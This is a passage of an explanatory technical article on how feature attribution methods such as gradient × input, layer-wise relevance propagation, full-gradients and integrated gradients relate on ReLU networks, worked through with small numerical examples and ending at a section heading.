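# How feature attribution methods relate on piecewise-linear neural networks: gradient × input, integrated gradients and their relatives

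## Linear regions and what an attribution is

A feature attribution method explains one output of a trained machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input (such as each pixel of a photograph or each word of a sentence) a score for its contribution to that output. Developers use these scores to debug models, and a doctor can use them to see which part of a retinal scan led to a model's diagnosis. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied one such method to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. The scores showed that the word "charles" pushed the network towards "yes/no question", even though the name doesn't indicate what type of answer a question calls for.

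The formulas for attribution methods such as gradient × input and integrated gradients look quite different, but the differences between the methods shrink or vanish on neural networks with ReLU activations. The output of such a network is an affine function (slopes plus an intercept) on each of many separate pieces of the input space, and several of the methods use little besides the slopes of these pieces.

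### ReLU networks

A neural network consists of layers of units. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result, z, then goes through an activation function. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the activation function max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets the rest to zero. A ReLU unit is called on when z is positive and off otherwise. The first layer takes the network's input, and each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it. A final weighted sum usually produces the output. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

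A network with two inputs and a single unit is enough to try out every attribution method by hand, and it serves as the running example:

f(x) = ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1)

The weights are 2 and 1 and the bias is −1. At x = (1, 1) the sum is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the unit is on and outputs 2. At (0, 0) the sum is −1, so the unit is off and outputs 0. The line 2x1 + x2 = 1 separates the two cases. On the side that contains (1, 1), f equals 2x1 + x2 − 1, with slopes (2, 1) and intercept −1. On the other side f is zero, so its slopes and intercept are also zero.

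### One affine map per activation pattern

Larger networks behave in the same way, with more pieces. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which units are on and which are off. Hold that pattern fixed, and each ReLU becomes a multiplication: by 1 if the unit is on, by 0 if it is off. For a whole layer, this amounts to multiplying by a mask D, a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. Take a network with two hidden layers (the layers of units between input and output), weight matrices W1, W2, W3 and bias vectors c1, c2, c3. With the masks in place of the ReLUs, its output is

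f(x) = W3 D2 (W2 D1 (W1 x + c1) + c2) + c3

and multiplying out the brackets gives f(x) = a_P·x + b_P, where P stands for the set of inputs with this pattern and

a_P = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1

b_P = W3 D2 W2 D1 c1 + W3 D2 c2 + c3.

The vector a_P is the regional slope, and the number b_P is the regional intercept. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) prove the general formula by induction in *AffineLens*. Each further layer multiplies the previous slope and intercept by a mask and a weight matrix, then adds its own bias to the intercept. Convolutional layers and skip connections fit the same scheme because they too are affine once the pattern is fixed. In the running example, W1 is the row (2, 1), c1 is −1, the mask is 1 and the last step changes nothing, so the slope is (2, 1) and the intercept is −1.

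A slightly larger network shows why the slope has to be computed from the whole product and can't be read from single weights. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) works through a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and no biases. Its first layer computes x1, x2 and −x2. At the input (1, 2) these are 1, 2 and −2, so the first two units are on and the third is off, leaving (x1, x2, 0). Before their ReLUs, the second layer's units compute x2 − x1, x2 and 0. The first two are on, and the third is off because a value of exactly zero counts as off. The output is the first unit minus the second, (x2 − x1) − x2 = −x1. The second feature passes through several active units with nonzero weights, but its effects cancel, so the slope in this region is (−1, 0).

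### The shape and number of the regions

A linear region is a set of inputs that share an activation pattern. In the example, the pattern requires x1 > 0, x2 > 0 and x2 − x1 > 0, so the region is the wedge x2 > x1 > 0. In any ReLU network, once the states of the earlier layers are fixed, each unit's z is an affine function of the input, so "on" or "off" is one linear inequality, satisfied on one side of a flat boundary. A region is therefore an intersection of finitely many half-spaces, which is a convex polyhedron, or a polytope if it is bounded. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proves this for every piecewise-linear activation, though it uses "polytope" for the unbounded sets too. The running example's two regions are half-planes. Within the unit square they are bounded, and so are polytopes. The unit is off in a triangle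 of area 1/4 and on in the remaining 3/4.

A unit in the first layer switches along a hyperplane in input space (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). A later unit's switching surface is flat within any one region of the earlier layers, so the argument above still holds, but the surface bends wherever it crosses an earlier unit's boundary. It can even intersect itself or fall into disconnected parts, as Gaines and Bi (2026) explain in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*. The output is continuous across every boundary, but the slopes jump, so two nearly identical inputs on either side of a boundary can have nearly identical outputs and quite different slopes.

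Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions of "linear region" in the literature, some based on activation patterns and others only on the function the network computes. Their small network has seven regions by activation pattern, two of which are rays with no area, but only three distinct affine functions. The choice of definition rarely matters for attributions, because neighbouring regions with the same slopes act as a single region.

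With n units there are 2^n conceivable activation patterns, but usually most of them do not occur for any input. Chu and colleagues trained a network of 22 hidden units on 20,000 points in the plane and recorded 266 of the roughly 4.2 million conceivable patterns. The number of regions grows quickly with more input dimensions and more units. In a box where every coordinate runs from −1 to 1, Wei and colleagues counted 43 regions for a trained layer of 16 units with two input dimensions, and 2,149,855 for a layer of 64 units with five. The maximum possible number grows exponentially with depth, but *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves a much smaller bound on the average over random weights. The most relevant result for attribution is in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), which shows that the average number of regions along a line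 grows roughly in proportion to the number of units. A straight path between two inputs therefore crosses far fewer regions than the whole space contains.

To list the regions exactly, Wei and colleagues start from one point in a bounded box. Their program finds which first-layer boundaries cut the box, works out the region around the point, and crosses each wall into the next region, solving small linear programs (optimisation problems with linear constraints) to check that there is a region on the other side. When it finds no new neighbours, it repeats the search inside each region with the next layer's boundaries. Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all weights, a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the input has features, whatever the network's width and depth. The difficulty is the number of regions. They stopped their own search at 8 million for a network with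 eight inputs and 128 units that predicts house prices. With a parallel version of the wall-crossing idea, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, listed 6.3 million regions of another eight-input network in under 16 minutes on a 64-core processor. An image has hundreds of inputs or more, and Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is hard in the worst case even with one hidden layer.

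Computing an attribution doesn't require a list of all the linear regions. One forward pass on the input gives its activation pattern P, which determines a_P and b_P. Other regions matter only when a method evaluates the network at other inputs.

### Two questions and a baseline

Knowing the slopes still leaves open what "contribution" means. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate two readings with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years:

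C = 1.05x1 + 10x2

Suppose the investor puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The capital comes to $115,000. Where should the next dollar go? Into the second investment, which returns $10 for it against $1.05. That answer uses only the slopes, and it would be the same for any amounts. But if the investor asks where the $115,000 came from, the first investment accounts for $105,000 and the second for $10,000, and the ranking is reversed. (The paper prints the second contribution as 1,000, which cannot be right given its own total.)

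Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of answer local and the second global, although both concern a single input. An attacker needs local answers to alter an image slightly and flip its classification. Global answers are closer to what people usually want from an explanation. In a linear model, either answer is easy to get from the other because the same slopes hold everywhere. In the running example, they hold only up to the line 2x1 + x2 = 1. At (1, 1), raising x1 by 0.1 raises the output by exactly 0.2, as the slopes predict. If those slopes held all the way to (0, 0), setting both features to zero would lower the output by 3, from 2 to −1. The actual output is 0 because (0, 0) lies in the other region.

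The question "Where did it come from?" also needs a comparison. The first investment's contribution is $105,000 compared with investing nothing, but $52,500 compared with investing $50,000. For a network, the input used for comparison is called the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution at input x relative to baseline x′ as a vector with one number per feature, which is that feature's contribution to the output at x. They reason that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause.

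In a network, a baseline input represents that absence. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image models and a vector of zeros in place of the word encodings for text models. They recommend checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero, so that the attributions account for the output itself. However, a low score is not sufficient. An image of a microscope, subtly altered so that the network gives "elephant" a score of zero, would pass the check, but traces of the microscope could then show up in the attributions. The choice of baseline is also not unique, since an image of random noise contains no objects either. For the running example, the baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0.

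### Four axioms

Attributions are hard to test by experiment because strange scores may come from either the model or the method. Sundararajan and colleagues could find no empirical test that reliably distinguished the two, so they turned to axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, formally restate three of these axioms but argue that the three together restrict methods too much.

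Completeness requires the scores to sum to f(input) minus f(baseline). In the running example the sum must be 2, so (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5) all qualify, but the slopes (2, 1) do not. Completeness also implies that if only one feature differs from the baseline and the output changes, that feature gets a nonzero score. The required sum depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0), where the output is 1, the scores must sum to 1. For this reason, Taimeskhanov and Garreau define completeness relative to one fixed baseline.

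Insensitivity to unused features requires a feature to score zero if the function does not depend on it anywhere in the input space. Somewhat confusingly, Sundararajan and colleagues call this axiom Sensitivity(b). If the running network had a third input with weight 0, that input would have to score zero everywhere. The axiom does not apply to the network's two existing features because, although both have zero slope at (0, 0), the network uses them elsewhere.

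Linearity in the model requires the attribution of a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Take the model g(x) = x1 at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Because g does not depend on x2, insensitivity gives the second feature a score of 0, and completeness then gives the first feature a score of 1. A method that satisfies all three properties must therefore give f + 3g the scores it gives f plus (3, 0).

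The remaining axiom is implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions, however their units are wired. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair:

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

When x1 is below 1, the inner expressions differ, but the outer ReLU is off in both networks, so both output zero. At (3, 1), both output 1, and the axiom requires a feature's score to be the same for both networks. Training can produce either version, depending on something as incidental as the starting weights. In the definition that Taimeskhanov and Garreau use, an attribution takes the function itself as its argument, so the axiom holds automatically, but it has to be proved for a method whose rules refer to individual units.

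## Gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation

Gradient × input multiplies each feature's partial derivative by the feature's value. On a ReLU network the partial derivatives at x are the regional slopes, so the attribution is

a_P ⊙ x

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The scores add up to a_P·x. Since f(x) = a_P·x + b_P, that total is f(x) − b_P, and the intercept goes to no feature. In the running example, the slopes (2, 1) and the input (1, 1) give the scores (2, 1). They sum to 3, although the output is only 2. The missing −1 is the intercept.

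Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, described gradient × input as a first-order Taylor approximation to the effect of setting the input to zero, and found that it gave much better pictures for images than the gradient alone. In the running example, the approximation correctly gives a drop in output of 2 when only x1 is set to zero and of 1 when only x2 is. It is wrong when both are set to zero, because the unit switches off before both inputs reach zero.

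With a zero baseline, gradient × input satisfies completeness only when b_P equals f(0). This holds when x and the baseline lie in the same region, and in any network without biases, where b_P and f(0) are both zero.

### The ε rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among its units, working backward one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call a unit's share its relevance. They define LRP by a conservation constraint, under which each unit must pass to the layer below the same amount of relevance it receives from the layer above. Many rules meet this constraint, and some of them explain the output poorly. For example, one could split a linear model's output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Every feature would then get a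 score with the same sign as the output, even if its term had the opposite sign.

The ε rule keeps the signs. Let x_i be the output of unit i in one layer, w_ij the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer, and z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j the sum that enters unit j's activation function. The relevance of the output unit is f(x). Each lower unit then receives

R_i = Σ_j [x_i w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j))] R_j

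where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero, and sign(0) counts as +1. Repeating the step down to the input layer gives one score per feature.

The running example has only one step. The output and z are both 2, and the two features contribute 2 and 1 to z. With ε close to zero, the scores are (2/2)·2 = 2 and (1/2)·2 = 1, the same as gradient × input.

The ε rule also agrees with gradient × input over several layers in the small network from the previous section, which has two inputs and two hidden layers. At the input (1, 2), its active second-layer units compute x2 − x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and the output is the first minus the second, −1. The ε rule starts with a relevance of −1 and gives the first unit (1/−1)·(−1) = 1 and the second (−2/−1)·(−1) = −2. The relevance of 1 then splits into −1 for x1 and 2 for x2, matching the terms of x2 − x1. The relevance of −2 goes entirely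 to x2. The totals are −1 for x1 and 2 − 2 = 0 for x2. The slope in this region is (−1, 0), so gradient × input also gives (−1, 0).

### Why the ε rule reduces to gradient × input

In a ReLU network, the ε rule of LRP computes a derivative, although Bach and colleagues presented LRP as an alternative to derivatives. They argued that derivatives at the input were of no use for their purpose, and that LRP would work even with activation functions that have no derivative.

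The proof works downwards from the output. The claim is that in every layer, as ε goes to zero, R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

The output is a weighted sum, f(x) = Σ_j w_j x_j + b, so its denominator and its relevance are both f(x). These cancel, leaving R_j = w_j x_j. Since w_j is the derivative of the output with respect to x_j, the claim holds for the last hidden layer.

Now suppose that it holds for some hidden layer, so that R_j = x_j · ∂f/∂x_j, where x_j = ReLU(z_j). Putting this into the ε rule gives, for the layer below,

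R_i = x_i Σ_j w_ij · [ReLU(z_j)/z_j] · ∂f/∂x_j.

The ratio in the square brackets is z_j/z_j = 1 if the unit is on and 0/z_j = 0 if it is off. These are the slopes of the ReLU, so the sum equals ∂f/∂x_i by the chain rule, and R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. Repeating the argument down to the input gives a_P ⊙ x.

Shrikumar and colleagues published a version of this proof in 2016. They follow relevance through two successive layers and show that each middle unit's activation cancels because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, give the induction and extend it to max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values. They treat each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1.

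Ancona and colleagues prove a more general result in their Proposition 1. For any activation function f (here the function of a single unit, not the network), ε-LRP equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the slope f′(z) at every unit. The equality with gradient × input for ReLU networks follows from this result and is the first part of their Proposition 3. Proposition 1 also makes ε-LRP easy to program, because deep-learning libraries let the user replace the derivative of an activation function in ordinary backpropagation with a few lines of code.

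### The conditions

The denominators must include the biases for the scores to equal gradient × input. Without the bias, the denominator in the running example would be 3 instead of 2, giving scores of (1.33, 0.67), which do sum to the output. With the bias included, the features receive (2, 1), which sums to 3, and the bias receives −1. Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share to be redistributed to the features. Splitting it equally would give (1.5, 0.5), which sums to the output but no longer equals gradient × input.

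The two methods agree only if the stabiliser ε is negligible. For an active unit, the ratio is z/(z + ε), which is less than 1, and these factors multiply along every path through the network. With ε = 0.1, the scores at (1, 1) shrink by about 5%, to (1.90, 0.95). At (0.5, 0.1), where z is only 0.1, they halve, from (1, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.05). *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies ε = 0.1 at every layer of a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of chaotic equations. The scores resemble gradient × input but are smoother, because ε damps units with small z. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the gradient version directly, since it contains no fraction and so needs no ε.

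Inputs where the output is exactly zero are also an exception. For f(x) = x1 − x2 at (1, 1), the ε rule starts with a relevance of 0, so it gives both features 0 however small ε is, whereas gradient × input gives (1, −1). The proofs divide by the output, so they do not cover this case. It will seldom arise in a trained network with a continuous output.

The equivalence also requires the activation's ratio f(z)/z to equal its slope, which happens only if each linear piece, extended, passes through the origin. ReLU meets this condition, and so does leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. An activation that clips z to the range from −1 to 1 does not, because at z = 2 its ratio is 1/2 but its slope is 0. Shrikumar and colleagues state the equivalence for piecewise-linear activations, which is therefore too broad.

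For smooth activations, gradient × input and ε-LRP differ because ε-LRP uses the ratio f(z)/z in place of the slope at z. The difference is milder for the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which passes through the origin, so its ratio is its average slope between 0 and z. At z = 2 the ratio is 0.48 and the slope is 0.07, so ε-LRP still assigns relevance where the gradient has nearly vanished, but the ratio never exceeds 1. The difference can be severe for the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. At z = 0.01 its ratio is about 50, against a slope of 0.25, and at z = −0.01 the ratio is about −50, so a tiny change in z can flip the sign of a huge score. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, has the same problem because it equals about 0.69 at zero.

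Ancona and colleagues saw the consequences in networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. With sigmoid or softplus units, ε-LRP concentrated its scores on a few pixels, and only ε limited the size of those scores. Bach and colleagues had motivated their rule with tanh and ReLU, noting that both functions output zero when their input is zero.

The cancellation also depends on the starting relevance. Classifiers usually end in a softmax, which turns the class scores into probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues start from the scores before the softmax, where the output is still a weighted sum and the cancellation works.

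### Other propagation rules

The equivalence covers only the ε rule, one of several LRP rules. The α-β rule separates the positive contributions to a unit from the negative ones and distributes relevance to each group in fixed proportions. Bach and colleagues require α + β = 1. Later papers, including *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), give β the opposite sign and write α − β = 1. The z+ rule is the case α = 1, β = 0, which passes relevance only to positive contributions. The γ rule adds γ times each weight's positive part to that weight, which increases the influence of positive contributions without removing the negative ones.

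The unit ReLU(3x1 − x2) has no bias, and at (1, 1) its output is 2. The rules divide this output quite differently:

| Rule | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| ε rule, ε → 0 (gradient × input) | 3 | −1 |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| z+ rule | 2 | 0 |
| α-β rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 |

Every row sums to 2, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. Only the first row matches what the unit does in this region, where x1 adds 3 and x2 subtracts 1. The z+ rule gives x2 a score of zero, even though removing x2 would raise the output from 2 to 3.

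These rules can still be written as modified gradients. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) rewrites the γ rule as a chain rule with altered weights, and interprets it as a smoothed gradient with a bias towards positive values. At γ = 0, the γ rule is the ε rule without a stabiliser. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) write LRP in general as a product of modified gradient matrices, and show how the rules differ in scale. Unlike their bounds for plain gradients and ε-LRP, their bounds for the α-β rule do not depend on the size of the network's weights.

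People use rules that depart from the slopes mostly because the pictures and test scores are better. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, report that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on one image network, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on a deeper one. Binder and colleagues removed parts of 1,000 test images, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly three networks' outputs fell. The attributions did worse when γ was too low or β too high. For one network, they give γ = 10 as an example of too low a value and γ = 1,000 as a suitable one, which makes the rule very different from gradient × input.

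In practice, people often use different rules for different layers. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* describes the γ rule as suitable for the lower convolutional layers and the ε rule for others. A heatmap labelled "LRP" may therefore differ greatly from a_P ⊙ x, and a reader needs to know which rule produced each layer's scores before applying the equivalence.

### Reporting the slopes and the intercept

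OpenBox, a method by Chu and colleagues, reports the affine function itself, without multiplying by x. For a given input, it computes each class's slopes and intercept in that input's region and presents the slopes as the features behind the decision. It can also list the non-redundant inequalities that bound the region, to show why the input belongs there. For the running example at (1, 1), OpenBox would report the slopes (2, 1), the intercept −1 and the inequality 2x1 + x2 > 1.

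OpenBox gives every input in a region the same explanation because they all have the same slopes, but gradient × input can vary within a region. At (1, 1) it gives (2, 1) and ranks x1 first, while at (1, 3), in the same region, it gives (2, 3) and ranks x2 first. In terms of the investor example, the slopes are a local answer and gradient × input is a global one.

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on small photographs of clothing. They trained one network to tell ankle boots from bags and another to tell coats from pullovers, then drew 600 test images for each. They compared OpenBox with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the input. OpenBox reproduced the networks' predictions exactly, but LIME did not, and some of its predicted probabilities fell outside 0 to 1. For about half of the images, OpenBox gave the same explanation as it gave for the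 most similar other image. LIME's explanations for similar images were consistently less alike.

The exactness follows from algebra and holds for any ReLU network, but the consistency is due in large part to the small size of these networks. Each had only ten hidden units, and the training images produced 78 activation patterns in the first network and 23 in the second, so similar images often shared a region. Similar images would share a region much less often in a network with thousands of units.

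OpenBox reports one more number than there are features, because it includes an intercept. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that the extra number is unavoidable if the scores are to have two properties. The scores should be constant within a region and depend only on its slopes and intercept, and the output should be recoverable from the scores and the input. The second property is a looser form of completeness, since the scores need not add up to anything. With D features, an affine function has D slopes and one intercept. They argue that D scores cannot encode D + 1 independent numbers, so two different functions must share the same scores, and the output cannot be recovered. Strictly speaking, this step requires the scores to vary continuously with the slopes and intercept, because some discontinuous functions can encode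 D + 1 real numbers in D, though they would not make useful attributions.

Their own solution, full-gradients, keeps a separate score for every bias in the network:

f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_k b_k · ∂f/∂b_k

The first sum is gradient × input. The second runs over all biases and equals b_P. To prove this, Srinivas and Fleuret treat each bias as the weight of an input fixed at 1, as Kindermans, Müller and colleagues do. The enlarged network has no biases, so its gradient × input scores sum to the output. In the running example, the feature scores are 2 and 1, the bias score is −1, and the total is 2. The bias score equals the relevance that the ε rule leaves with the bias.

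The decomposition is exact, but it may not give users the explanation they wanted. Srinivas and Fleuret consider the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the ReLU is off, the slope is zero and the output is 1. Full-gradients assign this 1 to the outer bias and nothing to x. But the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and the scores don't reflect this. Methods with a baseline other than the input address this problem by using information from outside the linear region containing x.

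A score for every bias is also hard to show to a user. In a convolutional layer, the same bias applies at each position of the image, so its scores form a map that can be laid over the image. FullGrad, the visual version of the method, takes absolute values, rescales the maps and adds them up. On a standard image network, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad scored lowest changed the output less than blacking out those scored lowest by the other methods tested, which suggests that FullGrad is good at finding unimportant pixels. But because of the absolute values and rescaling, the scores no longer add up exactly to the network's output. Signs also matter for some tasks, such as turning an image of an 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, and a version without absolute values did better on that task.

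### Moving the zero point

All the methods that multiply by x treat zero as a special value. But data rarely have a natural zero, and programmers often shift them before training. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) use such a shift as a test in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They add a constant vector m to every input and subtract w·m from the bias of each first-layer unit with weights w. This leaves every z, all later activations, the output and the gradient unchanged.

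For the running example, let u = x − 1 for both features. The same model in the new coordinates is

ReLU(2u1 + u2 + 2).

The input x = (1, 1) becomes u = (0, 0). The output is still 2 and the slopes are still (2, 1), but gradient × input falls from (2, 1) to (0, 0). The intercept rises from −1 to 2 and now accounts for the whole output. The ε rule also gives (0, 0), since neither feature contributes anything to z. OpenBox reports the same slopes with a new intercept. Full-gradients still sum to 2, but the whole sum now comes from the bias.

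Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST digits, using a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and 98.3% accuracy. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, the same shift as in the running example. The gradients were identical, but gradient × input and LRP produced different pictures. Black background pixels are zero in the first coding, so they cannot receive a score. They can in the second coding, where the fully white pixels of the digit are zero instead. Part of the pictures' crispness therefore comes from how the image is coded. Kindermans and colleagues had already noticed in 2016 that the ε rule's sharp outlines on MNIST were partly due to zero-valued pixels, and that the outlines deteriorated when they added noise.

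An adversary can choose the shift to produce almost any explanation. To get the scores s for an input x, the adversary sets each m_i to s_i divided by the corresponding slope, minus x_i, provided that the slope is not zero. In the running example, getting the scores (5, −3) takes the shift m = (1.5, −4), which changes the input to (2.5, −3) and the bias to −1 − (2·1.5 − 4) = 0. The model still outputs 2, and the scores also sum to 2, so checking completeness would not reveal the manipulation. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the target explanation for an image of a digit. They limited the shift so that the digit remained visible, and the cat appeared in the explanation.

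Kindermans and colleagues conclude that such methods are unreliable because the scores change while the model's behaviour does not. A defender could reply that the new coordinates change what the input is compared with. Gradient × input compares the input with zero, and in the new coordinates zero is the input (1, 1), so there is no difference to explain. Implementation invariance is not violated either, since the two formulas are different functions of their own inputs. But this defence only works if the user knows what zero stands for, and a heatmap does not show that. They suggest normalising the data as a partial remedy, but note that it cannot guarantee reliability for every transformation.

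Using an explicit baseline x′ removes the dependence on the coding. The scores become a_P ⊙ (x − x′), and the baseline shifts along with the data. In the running example, the baseline (0, 0) becomes (−1, −1), but the difference x − x′ is (1, 1) and the scores are (2, 1) in both codings. They still sum to 3, because the slopes come from the region around x and the baseline lies in another region.

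## Integrated gradients as an average over regions

Integrated gradients (IG) uses the slopes of every region between the baseline and the input, instead of only those around x. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed it together with their axioms. The score of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. The integral is the average partial derivative on the straight line between the two points. Economists already knew the formula as the Aumann–Shapley method, which divides the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands.

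On a piecewise-linear network, the integral becomes a finite sum. Let λ_r be the share of the path that lies in region r, and a_r the slopes there. Since the slopes don't change within a region,

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · Σ_r λ_r a_{r,i}.

In the running example, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where z = 3α − 1. The unit is off until α = 1/3 and on afterwards. The slopes are (0, 0) for the first third of the path and (2, 1) for the rest, so the scores are (4/3, 2/3). They sum to 2, as completeness requires.

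The IG scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) for any piecewise-linear network. The two ends of the segment in region r share an intercept, which cancels, so the output changes by exactly λ_r a_r·(x − x′) along the segment. Adding these changes over all regions gives the sum of the IG scores. It also gives f(x) − f(x′), because the output is continuous and each segment starts at the value where the previous one ended. IG also satisfies the other axioms, because an unused feature has zero slope everywhere, an average is linear in the model, and the slopes depend only on the function, not on how the network implements it.

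In the running example, IG multiplies both scores of gradient × input by 2/3, so the ranking stays the same. With more units, the ranking can change. Consider the running example with an extra term that rises with x2 and levels off at x2 = 0.5:

h(x) = ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1) + 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x2)

The path to (1, 1) now passes through three regions:

| Part of the path | Share | Slopes of h |
|---|---|---|
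| α from 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 | (0, 2) |
| α from 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/6 | (2, 3) |
| α from 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 | (2, 1) |

The weighted averages give IG scores of (4/3, 5/3), while gradient × input gives (2, 1). Both pairs sum to the output, 3, though gradient × input does so only because the intercept in the last region is zero. The two methods rank the features in opposite orders because gradient × input misses most of what x2 contributed, which came earlier on the path. The same thing happens with 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where full-gradients gave x a score of 0. On the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so IG gives x a score of 2 · 1/2 = 1, the whole output.

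Like a_P ⊙ (x − x′), IG gives the same scores when a feature is shifted or rescaled consistently in the input, the baseline and the model. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) calls this property affine scale invariance. For example, converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't change its score, because the difference x_i − x′_i shrinks by a factor of 1.8 and the slope grows by the same factor.

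### Why kinks do no harm

The output of a ReLU network has a kink wherever the slopes jump, and the partial derivatives usually do not exist there. This rarely matters for IG, because a path normally crosses a boundary at a single point, which has no length and so adds nothing to an average over the path.

The exception is a path that runs along a boundary. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that the points where the partial derivatives are discontinuous have zero volume in the input space. But a line also has zero volume, so the whole path could consist of such points. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example max(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The path lies along the function's kink, the diagonal x1 = x2, so IG is undefined.

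Software would still return scores, because deep-learning libraries assign ReLU a slope at zero, usually 0. But the scores would depend on how the programmer wrote the function. With a slope of 0, ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 gets the scores (0, 1), while ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 gets (1, 0). The two networks compute the same function, so implementation invariance fails in this case. Moving the input slightly off the diagonal makes IG well defined again, but IG then gives the entire score to the larger feature.

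When the path does not run along a kink, IG on a ReLU network is the limit of IG on smooth networks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace every ReLU with a softplus function

s_t(z) = ln(1 + e^(tz)) / t

which approaches ReLU as t grows. They prove that the slopes of the softplus network converge to those of the ReLU network at almost every point of the input space. If almost all of the path consists of such points, the IG scores converge as well. In the running example, the softplus version gets scores of about (1.21, 0.60) at t = 1, and at t = 10 they already agree with (4/3, 2/3) to four decimal places.

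On the diagonal of max(x1, x2), the softplus version gives (0.5, 0.5) for every t, however the programmer writes the function. That is a sensible way to treat two tied features, but it differs from both answers above.

### Finding every crossing

The regional formula requires the exact points where the path enters a new region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm, ExactLine, that finds them all.

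ExactLine starts by computing each first-layer unit's z at both ends of the path. Between the ends, z changes linearly with α. If it is q at the baseline and r at the input, it reaches zero at

α = −q / (r − q)

and the unit switches there if this value lies between 0 and 1. For the network h, the first unit goes from −1 to 2 and switches at α = 1/3. The second goes from 1 to −1 and switches at 1/2. ExactLine cuts the path at these points. On each piece, the first layer's output is affine in α, so the z of every second-layer unit changes linearly too. The program repeats the calculation piece by piece, then moves on to the next layer. At the end, no unit switches within any piece, and one gradient at each piece's midpoint gives the slopes a_r. *SyReNN* (2021), which describes a later analysis tool, computes IG from the same kind of sum.

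Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that the gradient is constant on each piece of the path when the cuts follow the units' switches. They distinguish these cuts from cuts made only where the output bends, which can miss changes in the gradient. For example, a ReLU network can compute |x1| − |x2|, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On the path from baseline (−1, −1) to input (2, 2), the output is always zero, so it never bends. But the gradient is (−1, 1) on the first third of the path and (1, −1) on the rest, so the IG scores are (1, −1).

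With l layers of d units, the number of pieces grows in proportion to d^l in the worst case. In practice, most units stay on or stay off along the whole path, and ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. On ImageNet networks it took over an hour, mainly because of their large max-pooling layers. Storing the activations at thousands of crossings could take hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so the program divides the path into sections when necessary. Rounding can slightly misplace the crossings, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found these errors to be small.

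### How much sampling gets wrong

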